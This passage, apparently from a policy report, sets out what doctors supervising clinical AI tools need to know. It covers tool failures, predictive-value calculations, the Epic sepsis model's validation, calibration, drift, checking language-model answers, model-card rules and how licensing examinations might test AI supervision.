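The doctor should be able to say what a tool's performance figures measure, in which patients, and what they leave out. A fracture tool with 95% sensitivity overall may do much worse on the scaphoid, a small bone near the base of the thumb whose fractures are easy to miss. For the CTG tool, the maker may quote the area under the curve, which measures how well the tool's scores separate babies in trouble from the rest. Santangelo and colleagues warn that a high figure does not show that acting on the alerts makes mothers or babies better off. The doctor also needs to work out how likely a particular flag is to be right, using a short calculation explained in the next section.

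#### Interpret the stated uncertainty

If the fracture tool shows 0.87, the doctor should know whether this means an 87% chance of a fracture or is just a score for ranking X-rays. With the CTG tool, the doctor should be able to tell a reassuring trace from a missing one, because if the sensor has been slipping for 20 minutes, the absence of an alert may mean only that the tool received no data. In the study of 227 radiologists described earlier, AI advice did harm when the AI's prediction was uncertain, so a doctor who cannot recognise uncertainty may rely on the tool when its advice is most likely to do harm.

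#### Detect an implausible output

To notice that an output cannot be right, the doctor has to compare it with something else, such as the original image, the physical examination or what the patient said. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a test in which five AI models, all since replaced by newer ones, read the same head scan. The patient had a stroke from a blocked artery, but one model reported a bleed, on the wrong side of the brain. Each side of the brain mostly controls the opposite side of the body, so a doctor who knew which arm was weak could have seen that the answer did not fit.

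With the fracture tool, the warning sign might be an X-ray on which the tool has marked no fracture, from a patient who winces when the doctor presses on the scaphoid. With the CTG tool, it might be a steady heart rate that matches the mother's pulse, because the sensor has picked up her heartbeat instead of the baby's. Doctors can make these checks only if the software lets them see the original image or trace, and Santangelo and colleagues consider that access a basic safeguard.

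#### Know the documented failures

Many errors look plausible, so the doctor has to know where to expect them. This item requires the doctor to name the errors already known from the maker, the hospital or published studies, and to look for them. The fracture tool might miss breaks under a plaster cast or mistake old fractures for new ones. The CTG tool might give more false alarms near the end of labour, when the signal is often poor.

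Language models have documented failures too. *Quo Vadis, AI-Empowered Doctor?* (Takahashi, von Liechti and Tarshizi, 2025) warns that a model may suggest a rare disease that closely matches the symptoms over a common one that only partly matches them, and may invent references. Most of the severe errors in the NOHARM tests were omissions, so a doctor using a language model should also ask what its answer has left out. All of this knowledge can go out of date when the maker updates the software.

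#### Explain the AI's role to the patient

According to FSMB's 2024 policy, doctors should tell patients when and how they use AI and be clear about what it can and cannot do. The New Mexico Medical Board's *Policy on the Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Medical Practice* (2024, revised August 2025) requires doctors to tell patients about their use of AI, including the AI's limitations or uncertainty.

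Explaining an AI result to a patient with a wrist X-ray might take two sentences. The doctor could say that a program marked a possible break, but it often mistakes this kind of shadow for one, and the wrist is probably sprained. An alert in labour may lead to an urgent caesarean within minutes, so the doctor or midwife needs to explain the CTG tool well before then. The Federation also expects doctors to be able to explain the diagnosis and treatment options independently, so a doctor who can say only that the computer recommends surgery would fail this item.

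#### Record reliance or override

The doctor records what the tool reported, what they decided and, if they departed from the output, why. For the X-ray, one line might be enough, saying that the AI marked a fracture but the doctor saw none and found no tenderness there. For the CTG tool, the record should also include times, so that a later reader can tell how long after an alert someone looked at the trace.

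One labour could produce dozens of alerts, and a doctor who wrote a note on each would have less time for the patient. The software should log alerts and overrides automatically, so the doctor only has to explain the decisions that mattered.

#### Report incidents

The doctor should know which events to report and to whom, and should report errors caught in time as well as those that reached the patient. One missed fracture under a cast looks like bad luck, but five in the month after a software update suggest a defect, which only someone who receives all five reports can see. A missing alert can also be an incident. If a baby is born in unexpectedly poor condition, the doctor should ask whether the CTG tool ought to have alerted, even if the staff had noticed the problem themselves.

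### How much of the inner workings a doctor needs to know

None of these items requires a doctor to know how the software computes its answer. Some organisations and researchers want doctors to know that too, while others think it unnecessary. A fair test of their proposals is whether a doctor could find the information and whether it would change what the doctor does.

#### Design and training data

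FSMB expects doctors to know about a tool's design, training data and outputs, so that they can assess its reliability and reduce bias. Takahashi and colleagues are more demanding. They want doctors to have some understanding of how developers train and evaluate deep learning models (the layered networks behind most modern AI), and to demand, when possible, that vendors tell them where the training data came from. That often won't be possible, because the details of how companies choose training data for language models are proprietary, according to the same paper.

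Information about a tool's training data is valuable when doctors can get it. A doctor who learns that all of the fracture tool's training images came from adults would know not to rely on it for a six-year-old. Knowing about a tool's design is much less useful. Learning that the fracture tool is a neural network with 50 layers, for example, probably wouldn't change any patient's care.

The Federation's demand for a "reasonable interpretation" of even a black box, a tool whose workings are too complex for people to follow, could mislead doctors. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes hip-fracture models that could use clues about the patient and the process of care instead of signs of the fracture. A doctor who had to interpret such a model's output would probably point to a faint line in the bone. That explanation would sound reasonable but be wrong,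 and giving it might make the doctor trust the tool more.

The Federation does not ask for a step-by-step account, so a board could interpret its wording as requiring only that the doctor know what information the tool received and whether the patient's other findings support its answer. Doctors could meet this requirement, and it would help them catch errors.

#### Validated results

For *Physicians' required competencies in AI-assisted clinical settings* (2025), Schuitmaker, Drogt and colleagues reviewed 58 articles and found disagreement about how much doctors need to know about AI's inner workings. According to some articles, doctors need not fully understand a black box as long as somebody can validate its results. One article's example was aspirin, which doctors used successfully for pain when nobody understood how it worked.

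Supervising doctors probably don't need to study computer science, but they should understand that an AI's accuracy can change when the hospital buys a new scanner or the maker updates the software, unlike an aspirin tablet, which is much the same in every hospital. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* cites a systematic review in which most radiology algorithms lost some accuracy when researchers tested them on data from elsewhere, and many lost enough to matter to patients.

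The aspirin example is also weaker than it seems. Doctors who did not know why aspirin worked could still learn that it made some patients' stomachs bleed, and avoid giving it to those patients. They knew how its effects varied between patients, not only that it worked on average. Another article in the review compared AI to modern cars, which people drive without understanding the computers inside, and called the same uncritical trust dangerous in medicine.

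#### The behaviour of the particular tool

Knowledge of how a particular tool behaves does best on both questions. Doctors can get it from the maker's instructions, the hospital's own tests and practice on the tool's past errors, and it helps them judge when to check the tool's output more closely. Santangelo and colleagues compare it to the competence a doctor needs to use ultrasound or a fetal monitor safely, and say they are not asking every gynaecologist to become a data scientist. Johl, Wang and Anderson (2026) note in *AI-PACE* that judging an imaging algorithm takes different competences from judging a language model's summary, so general knowledge of AI is unlikely to be enough.

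One drawback is how much a doctor would have to learn. The amount looks manageable for now, because the 1,692 doctors in the AMA's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) reported an average of 2.3 uses of AI, mostly for documentation and summaries. It would be harder to manage for a doctor who supervised ten diagnostic tools.

A more serious drawback is that doctors can't be taught about failures that nobody has found yet. This is the best reason to teach them a little about how AI works. Two facts seem especially useful. A classifier may rely on irrelevant patterns in its training data, so it can be accurate in one hospital but fail in another where those patterns don't hold. A language model can also give an answer that is fluent but false. A doctor who knows these facts can anticipate errors that the instructions don't mention.

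The standard should therefore require doctors to know how the tool behaves, these two general facts, and whatever the maker discloses about the patients in the tool's data. If the maker has not disclosed whether it tested the tool on pregnant women, the doctor should notice the gap and not rely on the tool for a pregnant patient. This recommendation is a judgement about what doctors can use, as none of the experiments described earlier compared doctors who had learned about a tool's design with doctors who had learned about its errors.

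### What the existing frameworks require

Schuitmaker and colleagues found that the articles often gave "minimal and ambiguous" descriptions of the required competences, and offered few suggestions for how doctors should acquire them. Their search ended in September 2023, and other researchers have since compiled much longer lists. *What the AI era doctor should know* (Hunt, Sprehe and colleagues, 2026) drew 37 competences and 170 learning objectives for medical students from 54 studies. *AI literacy in undergraduate medical education*, a review from July 2026, still found no single standard classification.

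The frameworks agree that doctors should know that AI has limits and can be biased, be able to appraise its outputs, understand the ethical and legal issues, and talk to patients about AI. They differ mostly in detail and emphasis.

The emphasis in Hunt's collection is not ideal for supervision. Theory and foundations of AI appeared in 46 of the 54 studies and supplied 49 of the 170 objectives, more than any other subject. Only nine studies contributed statements on the competence covering a model's performance, validation and errors. Nearly half of the sources were editorials or opinion pieces, and only eight described a pilot curriculum with evaluated outcomes. Critical appraisal of AI outputs, the subject closest to a supervising doctor's work, relied more on opinion pieces than theory did. It lost 9 of its 33 objectives when the researchers left those pieces out, while theory lost 5 of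 49.

*AI Competency* (2026) describes four usual steps in developing a medical competence: listing what people need to be able to do, training them, assessing them and setting a pass level. It finds that much of the discussion about AI has focused on the first step.

#### The AAMC competencies

The Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC) set out to produce a national list of AI competencies for medical students, trainees and practising doctors. According to its *Artificial Intelligence Competencies Across the Learning Continuum*, a working group drafts the competencies, then revises them using focus groups and a modified Delphi process, in which participants comment on successive drafts until they approach agreement. The AAMC planned to publish the final report in fall 2026.

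A common list of competencies should help medical schools teach the same things, but a licensing board should be careful about adopting it as a requirement. The AI competencies belong to AAMC's *New and Emerging Areas in Medicine Competency Series*, which is "not intended for high-stakes assessment or for purposes of accreditation". A test that could lead to a doctor losing their licence is a high-stakes assessment. The board would have to turn each competency into something it could observe, and decide how well a doctor has to do it.

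#### New Mexico's "basic understanding"

New Mexico's policy says that every licensee who uses AI in any clinical capacity should show "a basic understanding of AI technologies", but does not define this. It only encourages continuing education in digital health and AI ethics. Yet under the policy, failure "to properly understand or oversee AI use" could count as unprofessional or dishonourable conduct, for which the board can fine a doctor or suspend or revoke their licence.

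In the board's defence, medical regulation has always used broad standards. New Mexico law requires doctors to practise with "reasonable skill and safety", which is no more precise than the board's standard, and a narrow rule about today's software would soon be out of date. But a board deciding whether a surgeon operated with reasonable skill can ask other surgeons what they would have done. Doctors have not supervised AI for long enough to have customs as settled as those in surgery. Until they do, a doctor in New Mexico cannot easily tell whether their understanding is good enough, and two board members could honestly disagree about it.

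A requirement is easier to test when it names something the doctor must do. The table lists suggested replacements for four vague requirements, one of which comes from *What and when*, a 2026 study that used expert consensus to draw up AI competences for medical students.

| Source | Current wording | A version that a board could test |
|---|---|---|
| New Mexico Medical Board | "a basic understanding of AI technologies" | State the intended use and main documented failures of each tool you use |
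| New Mexico Medical Board | "aware of the limitations and biases" | From a set of patients, pick out those for whom the tool's accuracy may not hold |
| FSMB | "a reasonable interpretation" | Say what information the tool received and which findings support or contradict its output |
| *What and when* | "Adapt to new AI technologies and methodologies as they emerge" | Before using a new tool, find its test results and say whether they apply to your patients |

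### What every doctor needs and what a tool's users need

Even doctors who never use AI tools have to deal with AI outputs. A family doctor may receive a radiology report that a colleague wrote with AI's help, or see a patient who has already asked a chatbot for a diagnosis. Every doctor therefore needs to know what sensitivity and specificity mean, why accuracy may not carry over to an unusual patient, and the two general facts about classifiers and language models. They should also know what to tell patients about AI, what to record and when to report an error. This knowledge doesn't depend on a particular product and should stay useful for years.

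Medical schools cannot teach this to every doctor the requirement would cover, because many graduated long before AI entered the curriculum. The AAMC reports that the share of US and Canadian schools with AI in their curricula rose from 53% in 2023 to 77% in 2024, but half of the doctors in the AMA survey had been in practice for about 20 years or more.

Users of a particular tool should know its intended use, which patients the maker tested it on, what its scores mean, how it tends to fail, where to find the original image or trace, and who receives reports of errors. An obstetrician may be able to explain specificity and still not know that the maker never tested the CTG tool on twins. Doctors also need to understand ideas that apply to any tool, because someone who has only memorised one tool's instructions may not know how to supervise its replacement.

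Doctors should not have to collect all these facts alone. Santangelo and colleagues argue that institutions share responsibility for training and technical support, and a hospital that buys a tool can get answers from its maker much more easily than one doctor can. Schuitmaker and colleagues also found little discussion of the time doctors would need to learn new skills, and warned that checking AI outputs could give them more work instead of less. This is a reason to keep the general requirement short and limit it to what would help a doctor judge or respond to an output.

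### Whether to require unaided clinical skill

The standard should include unaided clinical skill, because doctors need it to catch many of an AI's errors. In the dermatology study, most of the AI errors that doctors failed to correct were on questions they had also got wrong by themselves. Knowing more dermatology might have helped them catch those errors, while knowing CORA's intended use would probably have helped little.

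*Deskilling*, the loss of a doctor's unaided ability after regular work with AI, therefore threatens supervision even among doctors who know their tools well. FSMB lists skill degradation among the harms of over-reliance. Several articles in Schuitmaker's review raise the same concern, and one compares doctors to pilots who depend on the autopilot and may be unprepared for a crisis. In the AMA survey, 88% of doctors were at least mildly concerned about skill loss, and those who had practised for less than ten years were more concerned.

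The review collected arguments and the survey collected opinions, so neither shows how much skill doctors are losing. The case for requiring clinical skill does not depend on this loss, because a doctor who never learned to read a CTG cannot supervise the tool properly either. A young doctor who has always had AI might never have learned.

It seems reasonable for doctors to give up skills that machines perform better, if those skills play no part in checking the machine's output. Schuitmaker's review includes predictions that some technical skills in diagnosis and surgery will become less important. An obstetrician supervising the CTG tool, for example, does not need to measure the variation in a baby's heart rate by hand, but does need to be able to read the trace, check it against the mother's pulse and recognise when she is becoming ill. The obstetrician would also need these skills if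 the software stopped working during a labour.

Supervising doctors should have to perform as well as a competent doctor in the same field can without AI. Requiring them to match the AI unaided would disqualify many good doctors wherever the AI is better than they are. If competent doctors still miss most of a tool's errors, a harder test for individuals is unlikely to fix this, and the hospital will need a safeguard that does not depend on one doctor noticing the errors.

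## The calculations and checks needed to judge a single output

Sensitivity and specificity describe how often a tool is right about patients whose condition is already known. A doctor looking at a new alert needs to know how likely the patient is to have the condition. A short calculation gives that probability from the tool's sensitivity and specificity and how common the condition is among similar patients.

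### How likely an alert is to be right

Suppose a hospital uses a sepsis alert with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% on a general ward where 2% of patients have sepsis. Out of 1,000 patients, 20 have sepsis, and the tool raises an alert for 16 of them. It also raises 98 false alarms, one for 10% of the 980 patients without sepsis. Only 16 of the 114 alerts, or 14%, are correct. This share is the *positive predictive value*.

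On a high-risk ward where 10% of patients have sepsis, the same tool does much better:

| Per 1,000 patients | General ward (2% sepsis) | High-risk ward (10% sepsis) |
|---|---|---|
| True alerts | 16 | 80 |
| False alerts | 98 | 90 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 14% | 47% |
| Septic patients with no alert | 4 | 20 |
| Share of patients with no alert who are free of sepsis | 99.5% | 97.6% |

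How much a doctor should trust an alert therefore depends on the ward. On the general ward, a patient who triggers an alert probably does not have sepsis but should get a second look. On the high-risk ward, the chance that the patient has sepsis is close to 50%. A maker cannot print one predictive value that holds for every hospital, so the doctor needs to know roughly how common the condition is among their patients.

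The last row of the table gives the *negative predictive value*, which can be falsely reassuring. On the general ward it is 99.5% even though the tool misses one septic patient in five, because 98% of the patients there don't have sepsis.

### Adding the alert to the doctor's own estimate

The ward's average is only a starting point, since the doctor usually knows something about the patient. A *likelihood ratio* lets the doctor combine that knowledge with the output. It is the number of times more often an output occurs in patients with the condition than in patients without it:

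likelihood ratio of an alert = sensitivity / (1 − specificity) = 0.80 / 0.10 = 8

likelihood ratio of no alert = (1 − sensitivity) / specificity = 0.20 / 0.90 = 0.22

The ratio multiplies the odds, not the probability. A doctor who thinks a patient has a 30% chance of sepsis puts the odds at 30 to 70, or 0.43. An alert multiplies the odds by 8, to 3.4, which is a probability of 3.4/4.4, or about 77%. Without an alert, the odds fall to 0.095 and the probability to about 9%.

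A 9% chance of sepsis is still high. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites research linking each hour of delay in treatment to a 4% increase in mortality. A doctor who seriously suspects sepsis should not dismiss the possibility just because no alert has appeared.

#### When the doctor and the tool use the same evidence

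Multiplying overstates the risk if the doctor has already counted the evidence behind the alert, as when the radiologist and the AI both responded to one shadow. If the doctor's 30% and the alert both came from the same fever, fast pulse and high white cell count, the right estimate is much nearer 30% than 77%. The multiplication is exact only if the two pieces of evidence are independent among patients with sepsis and also among patients without it.

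It is safer to start from the ward's sepsis rate, update it for the alert, and then adjust only for information the tool did not have. On the high-risk ward, an alert brings the probability of sepsis to 47%, or odds of 80 to 90. Suppose a nurse reports that the patient has become confused, and the tool does not receive this information. If such confusion is twice as common in septic patients as in the others (an invented figure), the odds double to 160 to 90, or 64%. To make this adjustment, the doctor has to know which information the tool receives.

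Repeated alerts can lead to the same mistake. Some tools recalculate a patient's score every 15 minutes, so two consecutive scores are based on mostly the same readings. A doctor who multiplied the odds by 8 again for the second alert would raise their estimate from 77% to 96% with almost no new evidence.

### The Epic sepsis model

Real alerts are messier than this example. The best-documented case is the sepsis model that Epic Systems, a maker of electronic health records, first released in 2018. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

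In 2021 a team at the University of Michigan led by Andrew Wong tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on nearly 40,000 hospital stays. They measured the area under the curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect tool gives 1. The team found 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83 in its fact sheet, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*. At the alert threshold the team examined, the model caught 33% of septic patients, and 12% of its alerts were correct.

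Epic's figure was correct for the definition of sepsis it used. One of the researchers explained in Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that the company had defined sepsis by billing codes, which the team considered imprecise and of little clinical meaning. A label can therefore give a correct figure that doesn't measure what the doctor needs to know.

The first version also used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects infection, so an alert that follows the order may only repeat the doctor's suspicion. Dutta and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which the area under the curve fell from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, when researchers counted only the scores from before treatment began.

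#### The second version

Epic released a second version in 2022 and let hospitals tune it on their own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient visits and stays in four US health systems. It beat the first version at every site. To compare sites, the researchers set the alert at whatever score caught 60% of septic patients. The likelihood ratios in the table are calculated from their published figures:

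| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Score needed for an alert | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Likelihood ratio of an alert | 3.5 | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

Sepsis was more than twice as common at Michigan as at MetroHealth, yet a smaller share of Michigan's alerts were correct. The two-ward example held sensitivity and specificity constant, but they differed between these hospitals. Wong and colleagues suggest that the model detects sepsis that begins outside hospital better than sepsis that develops in inpatients with complicated illnesses. Dutta's team tested the same version at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in the north-eastern US, and found an area under the curve of 0.90 in emergency departments, 0.82 on wards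 and 0.76 in intensive care.

Doctors should not assume that a sepsis alert is more likely to be right where sepsis is more common. The sickest patients have sepsis more often, but the tool can also be worst at telling which of them have it. The only way to know which effect is larger is to measure the share of alerts that turn out to be right in the doctor's own hospital, preferably on the same kind of ward.

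The doctor also has to know what counts as a correct alert. In the table, an alert is correct if the patient develops sepsis at any later point in the stay. An alert is much less likely to be correct if sepsis has to begin within the next 12 hours. Wong and colleagues found that staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each such case.

A model's reported sensitivity covers only the patients included in the study. This model cannot give reliable scores in the first hour without a blood count, so the researchers excluded patients who became septic in that hour and had no blood count. This removed 30% of the septic patients at Michigan. If the model caught 60% of the remaining 70%, it gave a useful warning for only about 42% of all patients with sepsis there, although doctors may have recognised many of the excluded cases without help.

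The evidence is mixed on whether the second version's scores still depend on the doctor's own suspicion of sepsis. In Wong's study, its accuracy dropped only slightly when the researchers measured it against the moment clinicians first appeared to suspect sepsis. Using the same definition of sepsis, Dutta and colleagues found no drop when they excluded scores recorded after the first blood culture or antibiotic order. However, the area under the curve fell to 0.75 when they kept only scores from before the first order for lactate, a blood test doctors often use when they suspect sepsis.

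### What a score means and when to act on it

#### Calibration

A tool has good *calibration* if its stated probabilities match how often the condition occurs. Of 100 patients to whom it gives a 30% risk, about 30 should turn out to have the condition. The area under the curve does not measure calibration, because it depends only on the order of the scores. Halving every score from a well-calibrated tool would leave the area the same but make every stated risk too low.

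Epic's sepsis score runs from 0 to 100, but at Mass General Brigham a score of 60 did not mean a 60% risk of sepsis. However high the researchers set the alert threshold, no more than half of the patients who reached it had sepsis. Under the most favourable definition of sepsis, the score differed from the observed risk by an average of 5 percentage points, which is a large gap when only 2.9% of the patients had sepsis.

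A doctor cannot check calibration from a few patients, but the hospital can check it by grouping past patients by score and counting how many in each group had the condition. If 200 patients had scores around 30 and 20 of them had sepsis, a score of 30 means a risk of about 10%, and the software should display that figure instead of the score.

#### Thresholds

Someone also has to choose the score that triggers the alert. A lower threshold catches more septic patients but raises more false alarms. In Dutta's data, a threshold of 9 would have caught 82% of septic patients, but 21% of all patients would have reached it, and only 11% of those had sepsis. Among patients admitted through the emergency department, the best balance was at a threshold of 18, which would have caught 69% of septic patients. At that threshold, 19.5% of alerts would have been correct, but more than a third of all patients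 in this group would have triggered one.

Each hospital chooses its own threshold, so doctors who change jobs cannot rely on their old habits for interpreting alerts. In Wong's comparison, a score of 20 would have triggered the alert at Michigan but not at the other three sites. A patient with no alert may also have a score just below the threshold, so it helps to see the score itself.

The threshold for an alert is different from the threshold for treatment. A doctor should act when

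*p* / (1 − *p*) > harm of acting on a patient without sepsis / benefit of acting on a patient with it

where *p* is the probability of sepsis. Suppose a doctor would accept nine unnecessary sets of blood tests to find one case sooner. The ratio is 1 to 9, so the doctor should order the tests whenever the probability is above 10%. If the same doctor would accept only three unnecessary courses of strong antibiotics for each septic patient treated early, the bar for antibiotics is 25%. An alert on the general ward, with a 14% chance of being right, would then justify the blood tests but not the antibiotics. On the high-risk ward, at 47%, it would justify both.

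Dutta's team reached a similar conclusion by calculating the net benefit of the Epic model at different thresholds. The model helped only when the threshold for acting was low because false alarms did little harm. An alert from a tool like this can be worth following up with an examination but a poor basis for treatment.

### When the figures go out of date

*Drift* is a change in a tool's accuracy after someone has measured it. A hospital that opens a cancer unit will treat more cancer patients, and the first Epic model did worse in hospitals with more of them, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. A new laboratory machine may give slightly different values for the same blood. A software update can replace the model. As of August 2025, Epic reported that 95 healthcare organisations used the second version of its sepsis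 model and more than 100 still used the first, so a doctor who has read about "the Epic model" needs to ask which version the hospital runs.

Dutta's team looked for drift week by week between March and August 2024 and found none. This is reassuring about ordinary fluctuations, but the model and its settings stayed the same throughout, and a hospital's mix of patients may not change much in less than six months.

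The tool can also change the data later used to judge it. An alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and the usual research definition of sepsis counts those orders as evidence of infection, so the alert can look right partly because it prompted them. Wong and colleagues warn of this in their own results, though the sepsis rate at their sites did not change noticeably after the new version arrived.

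An individual doctor will rarely notice drift. If 14% of alerts are normally right, a doctor who sees 20 alerts in a month should expect about three true ones, but would see one or none in roughly a fifth of months by chance. A hospital that pools 500 alerts should expect 70 true ones, and if it finds only 35, something has gone wrong. Doctors should still report problems that don't show up in the count, such as a burst of alerts the day after an update, to whoever keeps it.

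### Checking a language model's answer

This arithmetic is hard to apply to a language model's answer, which may contain a diagnosis, several facts about the patient and a plan. Each of these can be wrong separately, and no single sensitivity figure covers them all, so the doctor has to check the content.

Suppose a 70-year-old woman has a fast pulse and low blood pressure two days after bowel surgery. A doctor gives the patient's notes to a language model and asks what is wrong. The model suggests dehydration, recommends fluids through a drip and describes her kidney function as stable.

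The doctor should form a view before reading the model's answer, even one as short as "sepsis 30%, perhaps a leak from the bowel, or bleeding or dehydration". Writing it down may not make the doctor more accurate, since going first gave doctors no advantage in the trial by Everett and colleagues. But it helps the doctor tell afterwards whether the model supplied a reason to change the estimate or only a fluent paragraph. It also gives the doctor something to compare with the answer when looking for gaps.

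The doctor next checks the facts against the record and finds that the patient's creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function, has risen by half since yesterday. Her kidney function is not stable, and failing kidneys are a sign of sepsis. The doctor should start with the facts the recommendation depends on, since a wrong creatinine matters more here than a wrong date of birth. If the answer cites a guideline, the doctor should open it and find the passage that supports the claim.

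Omissions are harder to spot. To find them, the doctor compares the answer with their own first view and with the usual steps for a patient like this. The answer omits blood cultures, lactate, antibiotics and a call to the surgeon. It also omits a bowel leak, which was on the doctor's own list. A standard checklist for the condition can help find such gaps.

Finally, the doctor asks what finding would change the answer. If the patient has a bowel leak, her abdomen may be rigid and very tender, which dehydration would not explain, so the doctor presses on her abdomen to check. As with the likelihood ratio, a finding is informative only if it is much more common with one diagnosis than with the other. The examination also adds evidence the model did not have. The doctor can ask the model which finding would matter, but somebody still has to examine the patient.

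Asking the model the same question again is a poor substitute for these checks. A second answer from the same notes, like a second alert 15 minutes after the first, adds little new evidence. Agreement from another company's model is slightly stronger evidence, but both models rely on what the doctor typed.

A doctor cannot do all these calculations and checks for every output. A draft letter mostly needs its facts checked. The full set is for answers that could lead to serious harm if wrong, including answers that advise doing nothing.

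#### Whether to trust stated confidence

Language models can also give a confidence level with an answer, in words or as a percentage. That confidence level, such as 90% for dehydration, is itself an output and needs the same calibration test as a sepsis score. The test is to collect many answers given with about 90% confidence, on similar questions and from the same version of the model, and count how many were right. If 70 out of 100 were right, doctors should read "90%" as 70% for that kind of question. They should not use the percentage in a likelihood calculation until someone has done this test.

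Even if a model is perfectly calibrated, its confidence in a diagnosis doesn't cover its choice of tests. It could be rightly 90% sure of dehydration and still leave out the blood cultures that would detect an infection in the other 10% of cases.

### Where a doctor can get the figures

For a device the FDA has reviewed, the first place to look is the label, which should give the intended use and the results of the manufacturer's tests. The doctor needs the sensitivity and specificity at the threshold the hospital uses, the definition of the condition, and the kind of patients tested. The area under the curve alone is not enough to work out what a particular alert means.

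A test on the hospital's own patients is better. Mass General Brigham ran the second Epic model for nearly six months before deciding whether to use it. The software calculated scores every 15 minutes and stored them without showing them to clinicians, so no alert influenced anyone's treatment. The researchers then compared the scores with what happened in 198,494 visits and stays, which gave them predictive values for their own patients at every possible threshold. Wong and colleagues say hospitals often skip this step, and they recommend local validation for anyone adopting the model.

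#### The model-card rule

For two years, US hospitals have had a third source. A transparency rule from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), the federal office that certifies electronic record software, took effect in March 2024. From January 2025, certified software that supplied a predictive tool had to offer users 31 facts about it, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). They included who built and paid for the tool, its intended use, known risks and training data, how well it performed, and how the developer would monitor it. People called the list a "model card" and compared it to the nutrition label on food.

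ONC has now abolished the requirement. Its proposal, described in Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026), would have deleted 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria. The final rule deletes only 14, but it still ends the model card and the duty to manage the risks of predictive tools, as Pennic reports in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (2026). The rule came out on 28 October 2026 and takes effect on 28 December, according to the Government Accountability Office's notice to Congress, *Department of Health and Human Services*. Until then, developers still have to provide the card.

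ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the cards during care, that compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and the federal non-discrimination rule. The first point is probably true. Dropping the requirement may also matter less than it sounds. Maya Sandalow of the Bipartisan Policy Center, a think tank, said in DHI's *What does the tug of war between AI innovation and regulation mean* (2026) that the government had not actively enforced it.

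But the cards were mainly for the hospital staff who choose, buy and monitor these tools, as some commenters pointed out, rather than for a doctor on a night shift. Most of the public comments opposed the removal. ONC's reliance on the FDA is also a weak answer for the many decision-support tools that the FDA does not review.

A card could not have replaced local testing. Epic's fact sheet gave figures for its first sepsis model, but they were a poor guide to how the model performed at Michigan. A card that stated how the maker had defined sepsis might at least have helped the hospital see why. Small hospitals probably have the most to lose from the change, because they are less able to run a test like Mass General Brigham's.

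Hospitals can still get the same information by requesting it. Nonalgorithmic recommends writing the 31 items into the purchase contract and requiring them again with every update. The hospital could then give doctors a single page for each tool, listing its threshold, the share of its alerts that are right on each type of ward, the share of cases it misses, the information it receives and the date of its last test. A doctor who has none of these figures can still treat an alert as a reason to examine the patient, but should not treat the absence of an alert as evidence that the patient is well.

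## How an examination could test the judgement of AI outputs

A doctor may know how to work out a positive predictive value and still accept a wrong AI output at the end of a long shift. An examiner has to show doctors outputs that contain errors to find out whether they catch them. The organisations behind the main US licensing examination and the radiology board's examinations are considering what AI means for them, but neither has announced a test of this kind.

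### What existing examinations cover

The United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE) may change after a study of what doctors now do at work. NBME, which runs the examination with the Federation of State Medical Boards, began this "practice analysis" in the last quarter of 2025. NBME's *Annual Transparency Report* (2026) lists the growing use of AI among the changes in medicine that made the study necessary. A panel of experts reviewed the examination's content outline and task list in January 2026 (USMLE, 2026), and their proposed revisions shaped a survey of practising doctors. The survey covers what doctors do, how often they do it and how much it matters for safe care.

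NBME expected to finish the survey in the third quarter of 2026 and to release the first results in the fourth quarter at the earliest. It did not expect to change the examination's blueprints in 2026. Neither NBME nor USMLE appears to have published any results by early December.

The survey may well show that most doctors use AI, but it will not measure how often they miss its errors. A board that wants AI in the examination may not have to wait for the survey. In June 2026 the USMLE programme announced that it had strengthened the nutrition content in all three parts of the examination, about two years after a published consensus on what doctors should know about nutrition. NBME describes its role as matching its tests to what the profession agrees is important, so a similar consensus on supervising AI could bring that subject into the examination.

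The American Board of Radiology already examines candidates on AI, but only on general concepts. Its examinations include a section on non-interpretive skills, which covers subjects other than reading images, such as ethics, safety and information technology. The board's 74-page *2026 Noninterpretive Skills Study Guide* (2026) covers AI in about two pages. These pages cover automation bias, drift and "black box" models. They also explain that a model can do well at the hospital where developers trained it and worse elsewhere (overfitting), and that the training data may not represent the patients (sampling bias).

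This is useful knowledge, but a candidate could define automation bias correctly and then accept an AI tool's wrong mark on the next X-ray. The American Board of Radiology's *A Few FAQs About the ABR and AI* explains that the board does not yet test the clinical use of AI tools because the field is changing too quickly, and too unevenly across thousands of hospitals, for it to reasonably set a standard level of knowledge and skill. The board accepts that it will have to assess the subject once AI is an expected part of effective practice.

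That is a good reason not to examine every radiologist on one company's product, but the board could still test supervision by giving candidates a tool's instructions and known failures beforehand and then seeing how well they use them. Waiting is also hardest to justify for radiologists, because so many of the authorised AI devices are for imaging.

### What each format can show

#### Multiple-choice questions

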